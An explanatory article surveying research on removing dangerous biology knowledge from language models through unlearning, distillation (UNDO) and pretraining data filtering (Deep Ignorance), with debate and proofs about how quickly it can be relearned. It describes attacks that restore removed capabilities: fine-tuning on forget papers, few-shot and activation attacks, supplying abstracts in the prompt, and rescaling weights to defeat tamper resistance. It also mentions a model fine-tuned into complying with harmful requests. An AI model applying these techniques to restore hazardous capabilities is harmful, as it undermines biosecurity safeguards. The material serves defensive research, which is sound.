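Leakage may be a bigger problem for real hazards than for these tasks. Korean has its own script, so an unlearned model can easily detect when to suppress its predictions, and its predictions on English text reveal little Korean. Dangerous virology, by contrast, shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary virology. When the team took a small model trained on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to tell stories about trees, the distilled student was still vulnerable to relearning. The language models were also poor at English, the skill they were supposed to keep. A loss of 4.94 means they typically gave the correct English token a probability of about 0.7%.

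### Damaging the weights before distilling

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which has three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the trained model. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage every weight in the copy. The result is the student.
3. Distil the teacher into the student until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has been through the pretraining data once.

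If $\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights, the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights of the kind used to start a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much of the original survives, while $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a fresh random weight. With both at 1, the student is a new network and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

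Lee and colleagues found that $\alpha$ matters far more than $\beta$, and that shrinking the weights without adding noise, with $\beta$ at zero, can also work. Shrinking alone destroys no information, because anyone could divide the weights by $1-\alpha$ to get the original model back, so the removal must then happen during the distillation that follows, when the student rebuilds its abilities from the teacher's outputs.

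The robustness scale runs from 0 for the unlearned model to 1 for the model trained on filtered data. On the language task, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute spent on distillation, and $\alpha = 0.2$ already improved it noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the student had to train on about 35% of the pretraining data in the language task, and about 20% in arithmetic, to recover the abilities it was meant to keep. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a label for every document.

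The saving in compute is less certain than the saving in labels. The 60–80% figure is a ratio of training steps, and each distillation step runs the teacher as well, which by a common rule of thumb adds about a third to the compute per step. The comparison also assumes that the developer has already trained the unfiltered model. A developer who knows in advance what to remove could filter the data and train once.

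UNDO held up better than the other methods Lee and colleagues tested on the two small tasks, including Representation Noising and a method that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Its advantage largely disappeared on a more realistic test. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP measures. UNDO made relearning slower than unlearning alone did, but some other methods had a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The student couldn't recover from heavy damage, as its accuracy on MMLU after distillation shows:

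| $\alpha$ (with $\beta = 0$) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting used in the small experiments, the model guessed at random, so Lee and colleagues used 0.25 instead. They attribute the failure to the small amount of distillation data, which was 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google used to pretrain the model. They expect a company with the original data and more compute to do better. That is reasonable, but the strongest results for UNDO come from models with at most 300 million parameters and from subjects that are easy to separate.

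### Objections from other researchers

On 13 June 2025, the team summarised the work in a post, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. The most detailed criticism in the comments came from a commenter who called the UNDO results underwhelming. He wrote that reaching even 50% robustness took around 30% of the compute used for pretraining, when one might have hoped for near-perfect robustness with 1%.

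The authors answered that no such trade-off between compute and robustness had existed before, and that they had measured it against a very strong attack. They also advised against giving the exact percentages much weight, because their distillation was probably inefficient. One participant in the discussion had expected distillation to take perhaps a tenth of the compute of pretraining. An author replied that the amount of compute had surprised her too, and suggested that the team might have pretrained the original models too briefly. The critic conceded that a light version of UNDO could be a useful trial run before a full distillation. Both sides thought that damaging only the weights most involved in the unwanted skill might take much less compute, though nobody in the discussion had tested this.

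The same commenter questioned whether Unlearn-and-Distill differs from filtering. An RMU model behaves roughly like a classifier that produces noise when it detects harmful text and otherwise predicts as usual. A developer could use the same small labelled set to train an actual classifier, then distil the original model while skipping any text the classifier flags. On this view, using a classifier reduces the number of labels needed, and unlearning adds little.

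Addie Foote, one of the paper's lead authors, replied that a teacher's predictions on harmless text can still reveal information the developer wants to remove. Suppose a company has data centres in two places, and the developer filters out every sentence about one of them. Given a sentence about the other, an ordinary teacher will assign a high probability to both locations, and the student will learn both. In a preliminary experiment on children's stories, a student distilled from an ordinary teacher did well on the forget subject even though that subject had been filtered out of the distillation data. Filtering was effective on the language task, where English and Korean text have little in common.

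The critic doubted that an unlearned teacher would avoid the problem, because RMU should leave predictions nearly unchanged on any text it does not recognise as harmful. He was only about 60% confident in this, and the claim was untested. A simple experiment would compare two students, one distilled from an unlearned teacher and one from an ordinary teacher on classifier-filtered text, with both methods using the same labelled examples. Until someone runs it, the case for unlearning before distillation rests partly on convenience. A developer can check and adjust the teacher's behaviour before distilling it, whereas the effects of filtering show up only after training. Even that advantage is limited, because a teacher that passes behavioural tests may still leak harmful knowledge to the student.

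### Could a cheap and robust method exist?

A few months after the paper, Lee went much further in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, arguing that robust post-hoc unlearning may be impossible, or at least impossible to do efficiently. Lee writes that existing methods don't work and adds, "I suspect that no method will." Lee's reasoning is that training produces weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many behaviours at once, so a capability depends on the whole structure and can't be cut out separately. Removing it means rebuilding much of that structure, and the effort grows with how much has to change. Methods that take little effort leave the structure intact, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect it to the outputs.

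Lee considers heavy damage to the weights necessary but not sufficient for robust removal, and allows that sparse, fully interpretable models might be an exception. Lee admits in a footnote to having no formal argument. The essay's main evidence is oracle matching, which changes a trained model only by training its outputs. This is a good reason to doubt methods that only adjust outputs, but it provides little evidence about methods that choose which internal directions to change.

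Some theoretical results resemble the conjecture. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) concludes that when a model is trained in several stages, an unlearning algorithm that ignores their order and uses only gradients from the forget set cannot match a model retrained without that set. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) concerns certified unlearning, which comes with a proof that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained model. If the proof must hold for every possible training algorithm, the method cannot do better than retraining. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses a thought experiment to reach a similar conclusion, but describes it as a tension rather than a strict impossibility. These results do not settle Lee's question, because a model could differ detectably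 from a retrained one and still take just as long to relearn the subject, and a developer needs a method for only one training procedure.

The experimental evidence against the conjecture is more direct. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), Sondej and Yang ran 50 unlearning runs and attacked each one the same way. The unlearning that happened before a run's retain loss rose by 0.1% mostly survived the attack, but fine-tuning usually reversed any later unlearning. This looks like the opposite of Lee's claim that damage is necessary, though the two findings may be compatible because UNDO repairs the damage before release. If a developer releases a model with its general abilities impaired, an attacker's fine-tuning will repair them and may also restore the unwanted skill.

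Xiao and colleagues also checked whether stronger initial forgetting alone explained the benefit of Minor Component Unlearning. Among models with nearly the same forget accuracy and similar loss on ordinary text, those trained with the method still recovered less after an attack. Neither of these studies included an oracle (a model that never learned the subject), so they show that methods needing little compute can improve, but not that they can match an oracle.

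Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, report a low-compute method that does come close to an oracle. Like UNDO, it shrinks weights and then distils, but it shrinks them towards a version of the model saved before fine-tuning taught it the facts to be forgotten. A few steps of training on the retain set then restore the wanted facts. The difference between this temporary model's predictions and the original's indicates the direction of the oracle's predictions, and the method extrapolates that difference to produce a target for distillation. In one test, the extrapolated change accounted for about 80% of the true gap between the original model and the oracle. The final model's behaviour was on average 3.7 times closer to the oracle's than the next-best method's was, and it stayed close under relearning attacks.

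This seems to contradict the oracle-matching result, since the method also trains the outputs of a model that already knows the facts. The most likely explanation is that the model learned those facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts added this way can be easier to remove permanently. The method also needs a copy of the model saved just before it learned the unwanted material, and no such copy exists for a subject scattered throughout the pretraining data.

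## Filtering documents: the Deep Ignorance models

The most thorough public test of data filtering is the Deep Ignorance project by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit that trains open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, varying only the biology documents in the training data. Under attack, the filtered models acquired the missing knowledge far more slowly than models that had learned it and then gone through circuit breaking recovered it. But one filtered model still reached the baseline's level on a main test, and filtering gave almost no protection when the attacker put the missing facts in the prompt.

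### Choosing what to delete

The pretraining data consisted of about 410 million web documents. Checking every one with a language model would take a lot of compute, so the filter begins with a keyword search.

O'Brien and colleagues built the keyword list from the forget set for WMDP-Bio, which consists of biomedical papers from PubMed. They ran 15,231 of these papers through Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then used the same model to remove terms that had little to do with biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flagged web documents that contained at least two of these terms. The other documents, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.

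The second stage is a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. The team fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite many of these as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the subject in other forms. The classifier scores each chunk of a flagged document from 0 to 1 and rejects the document if any chunk scores above the low threshold of 0.0105.

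Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About half of that went into generating synthetic examples for the classifier.

Most of the experiments use two versions of the filter:

- The strong filter uses the keyword list alone and deletes everything it flags. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase of training.
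- The weak filter deletes the same pretraining documents but adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The team filled the gap with flagged documents that the classifier had approved.

The two resulting models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training.

Both filters delete a lot of harmless text. On labelled test documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the forget papers, but only 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to the forget set. That share fell to 44% when the test included ordinary web pages. Even with the classifier, the filter deleted a news report about oil prices during a wave of Covid, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about disguising source code. The team did not measure error rates on the training data, because they would have had to label a large sample of it.

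### What the filtered models know

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were half web text and half more selective material, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and examples of following instructions. The team put extra science into this last phase so that the unfiltered baseline would learn enough biology for a filter to make a measurable difference. The filtered models repeated some text to reach the same total. All other settings were identical, so differences between the models should come from the filter, apart from chance variation between training runs.

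To measure those differences, the team used their two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, one multiple-choice and one cloze, because the original's answers are too easy to guess. Three larger models chose correctly 50–55% of the time when given only the answer options without the questions, and all three were right on the same 405 questions. The strong-filter model scored 49% on those questions and 35% on the rest, so its overall score of 40% would have overstated its knowledge.

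*Deep Ignorance* also considers whether the filtered models might be less familiar with multiple-choice tests, since the filter could have deleted practice material. Further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the baseline and weak-filter models by about two points each, so the gap between them barely changed.

The table gives scores before any attack, taken from EleutherAI's model card for the baseline, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. Some models also had latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's activations to bring back the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to suppress it anyway. The "extra-weak" filter uses both stages throughout but deletes a document only if the classifier's score exceeds 0.5.

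| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 54.1% |
| Circuit breaking + LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 56.4% |
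| Weak filter + circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 56.5% |
| Weak filter + circuit breaking + LAT | 30.0% | 23.9% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Strong filter + circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% | 52.6% |
| Strong filter + circuit breaking + LAT | 27.8% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 56.6% |

The weak and strong filters are hard to tell apart on the multiple-choice test, where a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The extra-weak filter deleted only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of those in the final phase, but it achieved more than half the reduction that the other filters did. Most of the relevant knowledge seems to come from a small share of the documents, and a more accurate classifier might remove it while deleting far fewer harmless documents.

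The baseline itself has little knowledge of biology. It scores only 18 points above guessing on the multiple-choice version and 11 points above on the cloze version. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scores 65% on multiple choice and 46% on cloze. The experiment therefore measures the removal and recovery of a modest amount of knowledge.

Filtering barely reduced general ability. The weak filter lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 points and the strong filter by 1.7. The weak-filter model's higher overall average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a reading test on which scores vary by several points between models. Any serious loss would probably show up in legitimate biology close to the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP-Bio, so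 the loss is least certain in the fields where it is likely to be largest. Rathi and Radford found that deleting individual tokens can reduce the unwanted ability as much as deleting whole documents, while preserving more of the wanted ability.

### Fine-tuning attacks

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for two passes over the WMDP-Bio forget papers, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They averaged four runs, two that changed all the weights and two that trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to an otherwise frozen model. The forget papers are close to ideal material for an attacker because they are the source of the WMDP-Bio questions. The filter's keyword list came from the same papers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would remove related knowledge that the papers don't cover.

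Every model improved under attack. The circuit-breaking model returned to the baseline's level after a little fine-tuning, while the filtered models stayed below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering resists tampering more than ten times as well as the post-hoc methods they tested. In their summary of the work, they count a model as tamper-resistant if its score remains below the baseline's after the attack. They do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

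The paper shows these results as curves, but an exact score is available for one attacked model, the strong-filter model after 6,500 steps of fine-tuning all the weights on the forget papers. The team released it as EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*. The starting scores differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate evaluation.

| Test | Strong filter, before attack | Strong filter, after 6,500 steps | Unfiltered baseline, no attack |
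|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 34.6% | 43.4% | 43.0% |
| MMLU | 44.3% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

On this test, the attacker recovered everything that filtering had removed, and the model lost less than two points of general ability. At the main attack's average of about 29,000 tokens per step, 6,500 steps come to roughly 190 million tokens. This is an upper limit on the number of tokens needed for recovery with this model, test and attack, and it is well below the 305 million tokens of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues say their models resist.

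The two results are compatible. The curves average full fine-tuning with adapter training, which may be a weaker attack. They also show the unfiltered model going through the same fine-tuning, which raises its score too, whereas the released checkpoint only has to match the unfiltered model's original score. EleutherAI picked that checkpoint because it scored highest on the multiple-choice test, so chance may account for some of the recovery. EleutherAI gives no cloze score for it, which would be more informative because training on biology papers can improve a model's guesses between options as well as its knowledge. Other researchers have since re-tested the released models.

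Even 190 million tokens is only about 0.03% of the tokens used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand more at little extra cost, but they think suitable text will be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they support this with another attack, which used 80,000 documents that the filter had deleted and the classifier had scored as most relevant. With the same number of tokens, these documents restored less knowledge than the forget papers did, especially on the cloze test.

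This does suggest that an attacker needs well-chosen text. The high cost of producing WMDP, which O'Brien and colleagues also cite, is a poor guide to an attacker's costs because it includes writing and checking the questions, while the attack uses published papers. The team expects truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble but leaves open how much that effort would affect an attack.

They also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, to imitate a customer adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not rise. This is better evidence than the main attack that the knowledge is missing, because WikiText contains little about dual-use biology. Filtering can still fail in other kinds of models. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that brief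 fine-tuning on related data restored a filtered capability in a genomic model.

### Attacks on prompts and activations

Filtering had less of an advantage against attacks that don't change the weights. One of these, the few-shot attack, put 16 other biology questions and their answers in the prompt, and circuit breaking withstood it better than filtering did. Filtering did better on average against the other prompt attack, which searched automatically for a string of text that would raise scores on a set of 32 questions.

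The latent-space attack added a perturbation to the activations at five layers, again tuned on 32 questions. It was effective against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test. Circuit breaking with LAT resisted the attack better than filtering did on multiple choice, but worse on cloze.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation gives the models general tricks for choosing between options. That seems likely, since a perturbation tuned on 32 questions can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of others. If the filtered models had still contained the knowledge, the attack should also have raised their cloze scores.

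### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned in training if that information is in the prompt. This matters more as models gain access to search tools. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a difficult multiple-choice question about each. They tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt.

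The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly matched the unfiltered baseline when given them. Filtering had removed facts about the subject but left most of the ability to read about it and use information from a passage. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking did much worse with the abstracts than models that were only filtered, because circuit breaking disrupts the activations whenever the text is about dangerous biology, regardless of where the facts come from.

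No defence withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies the facts that filtering took out. An attacker who already has the right document therefore doesn't need to train all the missing knowledge back into the model, so the number of tokens that retraining would take overstates the protection.

O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone with a search tool could also read the documents without a model's help, which limits what the model adds. They add that this weakness could be useful in closed models, because a company could train a model without dual-use biology and let only trusted customers connect it to a database on the subject.

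### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

The team also ran their full set of attacks on filtered models that had gone through circuit breaking, with and without LAT. The combination clearly improved resistance to the few-shot and latent-space attacks, where filtering alone had been weakest, but it helped at most slightly against fine-tuning.

The scores before any attack suggest why. Adding circuit breaking to the weak-filter model lowered its multiple-choice score from 34.0% to 25.5% but left its cloze score at 26.8%. If the model had retained much knowledge of the subject after filtering, circuit breaking should have lowered both scores. It seems mainly to have disrupted whatever the model used to choose between the options. Fine-tuning can repair that, but the attacker still has to teach the model the missing biology, as with filtering alone.

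Adding circuit breaking to filtering can also reduce general ability. Circuit breaking lowered the strong-filter model's score from 43.2% to 39.5% on MMLU and from 55.9% to 48.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. With LAT included, the MMLU score fell only to 42.1%, and the HellaSwag score did not fall.

This experiment is a poor test of whether shaping a model during training makes later unlearning last longer. It applies circuit breaking, a post-hoc method, to the filtered models, but those models knew too little about the subject for circuit breaking to remove much.

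### False biology and harmful behaviour

If leaving out true biology helps, adding false biology might help more, since an attacker would have to correct the model's mistakes as well as fill the gaps. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the forget papers. In one, it changed names, numbers and technical terms so that the errors would look plausible to a non-expert. In the other, it replaced most of the content with scrambled high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the final phase of training for strong-filter models.

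The false documents slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack on the multiple-choice test. In the other evaluations they did not improve on filtering alone, and they often raised the models' biology scores. The team suggests that text written in the style of biology, even when false, made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions. They also suspect that the falsehoods did not form a coherent set of beliefs, because Claude rewrote each paper separately and could contradict itself. If the second explanation is right, more consistent false documents might work better, since Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents.

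Filtering also did little to stop harmful behaviour that doesn't depend on specialised facts. The team tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of compliance.

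O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with any request. A model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text, or from a few examples in a prompt. The evidence for this distinction is thin, because it comes from comparing small models trained by different teams with different filters. If the distinction is right, the resistance seen with biology would extend to other specialised knowledge, but not to harmful behaviour in general.

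### What developers disclose

AI companies have given few details about how they filter their training data. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes this statement. It also quotes Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, complaining that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributes to competition and worries about copyright.

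The 2026 conference version of the Deep Ignorance paper cites 2025 statements about filtering from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the statements explains precisely what the company removed, how much it removed, how it did so or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company's filter resembles the paper's strong filter, which deleted one document in twelve, or its extra-weak filter, which deleted fewer than one in a hundred.

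In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with and one without text that a classifier had flagged as useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the unfiltered models' advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. By the same measure, the strong filter in Deep Ignorance removed 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test, although the two experiments used different models and tested different subjects.

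The Anthropic team also found that a classifier's accuracy on test documents was a poor predictor of how well it filtered training data. The most accurate classifier they compared, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model. They then tried having Claude check the documents that the smaller model flagged. This made the result worse, and the trained model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filtering. They suggest the cause was the synthetic text they had used to compare the classifiers, which may have differed too much from real training data.

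Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, and they do not say whether the company has used the filter for any released Claude model.

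## Whether missing information is what slows recovery

Casper attributed the resistance of the filtered Deep Ignorance models to their having no hidden knowledge to bring back. In a statement published by the University of Oxford, he said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Rosati and colleagues disputed this explanation in October 2026. They gave a sound proof that the amount of information in a released model cannot, by itself, guarantee slow recovery. They also re-tested two of the Deep Ignorance models and concluded that filtering may have added little or nothing to their resistance, but the re-test supports only a much weaker conclusion.

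### What counts as information

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, in bits, and $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains after someone learns $B$. The mutual information is one bit if $A$ is a fair coin toss and $B$ is an accurate report of it, and zero if $B$ is a different toss.

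Rosati and colleagues analyze data filtering using the mutual information between the harmful documents and the trained weights. They treat the documents as a random draw from everything that might have been written on the subject. If the developer deletes them all before training, the weights cannot depend on the draw, so the mutual information is zero. They analyze unlearning using the mutual information between the correct answers and the model's representations. When that is zero, no classifier can use the representations to improve its guesses.

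For filtering, the measure counts only information about the deleted documents. A model that has read plenty of ordinary virology but no weapons virology has no such information, yet it may already know most of what it needs to learn those documents quickly.

A developer would like a guarantee that any model with less than a given amount of information about a subject needs some minimum number of updates to learn it. The proof shows that if the guarantee depends only on the amount of information, this minimum can't be higher than one update, even for a model with no information about the subject.

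### The same function with different weights

Two sets of weights can compute the same function and still respond differently to training. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $abx$. If both weights are 1, multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a small training step changes the product $ab$ by an amount proportional to $a^2 + b^2$. That sum is 2 for the original weights and about 100 for the rescaled ones, so at the same learning rate, the rescaled model initially learns about 50 times as fast.

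In the general case, the weights form two blocks. One is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the other by $1/\alpha$, which corresponds to the matrix

$$A_\alpha = \mathrm{diag}(\alpha I,\ \alpha^{-1} I)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose this change never affects the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient at the rescaled weights is $A_\alpha^{-\top}$ times the original gradient, and translating the resulting step back into the original weights multiplies it by $A_\alpha^{-1}$. Training the rescaled model is therefore the same as training the original with every gradient multiplied by

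$$P_\alpha = A_\alpha^{-1}A_\alpha^{-\top} = \mathrm{diag}(\alpha^{-2} I,\ \alpha^{2} I)$$

A matrix that adjusts the gradient in this way is called a preconditioner. With $\alpha = 10$, it makes the steps for the first block 100 times smaller and those for the second block 100 times larger. This equivalence is exact for plain gradient descent, but other optimisers need separate analysis.

Rescaling is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information. A guaranteed minimum recovery time based only on information must therefore be the same for every rescaled version of a model, and it can be no higher than the recovery time of the version that recovers fastest.

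Developers can also use rescaling as a defence. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) increased how much certain weight matrices stretch their inputs in the directions they stretch most, then inserted extra layers that cancelled the effect on the output. This makes the loss surface more sharply curved, so an attacker has to train in smaller steps. Applying the change to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds. But they proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training if they accept a larger model. They therefore see a use for such methods against accidental misuse, but not against a determined attacker.

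An attacker therefore needs no new text to overcome a delay caused by how the weights are arranged, but still has to supply any facts the model lacks.

### No information, but recovery in one step

Rosati and colleagues built a very small model to show that a capability can be recovered almost instantly even when the model has zero information about it. The input $X$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is $Y = X$. The model has one weight, $a$, and outputs $aX$. The developer never trains it on this task and releases it with $a = 0$. Its output is always zero, which gives no information about the answer, and its weight contains no information about the harmful data.

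The attacker's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which has a gradient of −1 at $a = 0$. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, which makes the model always right. The developer could add separate weights for a useful skill, and the attack would not change them.

In a variant with the output $abX$, ease of recovery depends on which weights the developer releases. The weights $(a,b) = (0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ both give zero output and carry zero information. Gradient descent starting at $(0,1)$ reaches $(1,1)$ in one step and solves the task. If it starts at $(0,0)$, it never moves because both gradients are zero, although an attacker could get around this by changing the weights slightly.

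These examples disprove the general guarantee, but they work because the missing capability is a single rule that one example reveals. Biology contains many facts that nobody can deduce from one another. Rescaling might help a model learn the contents of a paper in fewer updates, but the attacker still needs the paper. The proof limits what a developer can guarantee about the number of updates, but it doesn't show that an attacker could succeed with little data.

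Rosati and colleagues also tried a similar construction on a language model with 160 million parameters. They froze most of the network and released versions whose outputs were identical and contained no information about the task of sorting news articles by topic. The versions differed only in the scale of one frozen matrix. The model typically reached 70% accuracy after one update at full scale, and after about 306 updates at one-fiftieth of that scale. Multiplying the learning rate by 2,500 would cancel the difference exactly, so the apparent resistance came entirely from keeping the learning rate fixed.

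Published defences can look strong for the same reason. In the earlier paper by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, a model protected by Tamper Attack Resistance scored only 31% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate. At ten times that rate, it reached 64% in about 66 steps.

### The order of training

The converse also fails, since a model can retain all the information about an example and still take as long to relearn it as a model that never saw it. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that always outputs its single weight, $\theta$. The weight starts at zero, and the model trains on several examples, one of which is harmful. The harmful example's label, $Y$, is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every safe example's label is 0. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, where $y$ is the label.

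With a training step size of 0.5, the harmful example moves the weight from 0 to $0.5Y$, and each later safe example halves it, so the final weight after $m$ later safe examples is $0.5^{m+1}Y$. The attacker then trains on the harmful example alone with a step size of 0.1. Each step reduces the error by a tenth, which multiplies the loss by 0.81. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the loss to 0.01 when training consists of five examples and $Y = +1$.

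| Position of the harmful example | Weight at release | Loss at release | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (last) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 12 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.281 | 16 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.383 | 18 |
| Second | 0.0625 | 0.439 | 18 |
| First | 0.03125 | 0.469 | 19 |
| Not in the training data | 0 | 0.5 | 19 |

The sign of the weight reveals the label in the first five rows, so the model contains one bit of information about the label in those rows and none in the last. Yet recovery takes 19 steps both for the model trained on the harmful example first and for the model never trained on it.

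Rescaling does not explain the differences in recovery time here, because the attack shrinks the error at the same rate in every row. The times differ only because later training has pushed some of the models further from the harmful answer. The example also assumes perfect precision. With enough later training, the weight would become so small that rounding could erase its sign, which holds the information.

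The team looked for a similar effect in a 160-million-parameter model by placing a fixed block of training on one task at different points in a stream of ordinary text. Recovery was generally faster when the block came later. Recovery time dropped sharply near the end of training for news classification and less for a text-generation task. The team did not measure how much information the weights retained, so this experiment supports only the claim that order affects recovery time.

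### Re-testing the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then attacked the unfiltered and strong-filter models, with and without a rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged. The attack trained each model on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates. The table gives average accuracy over three random seeds, with standard deviations.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
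|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 |
| Filtered | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues describe the original resistance results as "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Later they limit their conclusion to these runs and this attack budget, and say their argument does not show that filtering is useless. The evidence fits this more cautious conclusion.

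Held-out accuracy is the better measure of whether the missing knowledge has returned, because a model can learn the answers to its training questions without knowing any other biology. On the held-out questions, rescaling reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only 100 of these questions, each score has a sampling error of about 5 points, in addition to the variation between seeds. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but these results don't rule out a real difference.

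Even the held-out score may partly reflect test-taking skill. The re-test used the full benchmark, including the 405 easily guessed questions that O'Brien and colleagues had set aside. Before any attack, the filtered model scored 49% on those questions and the unfiltered model 73%. If training on multiple-choice questions raised the filtered model's score on that group to 73% and changed nothing else, its score on the whole benchmark would rise by nearly 8 points. A cloze test would help separate this effect from real knowledge of biology.

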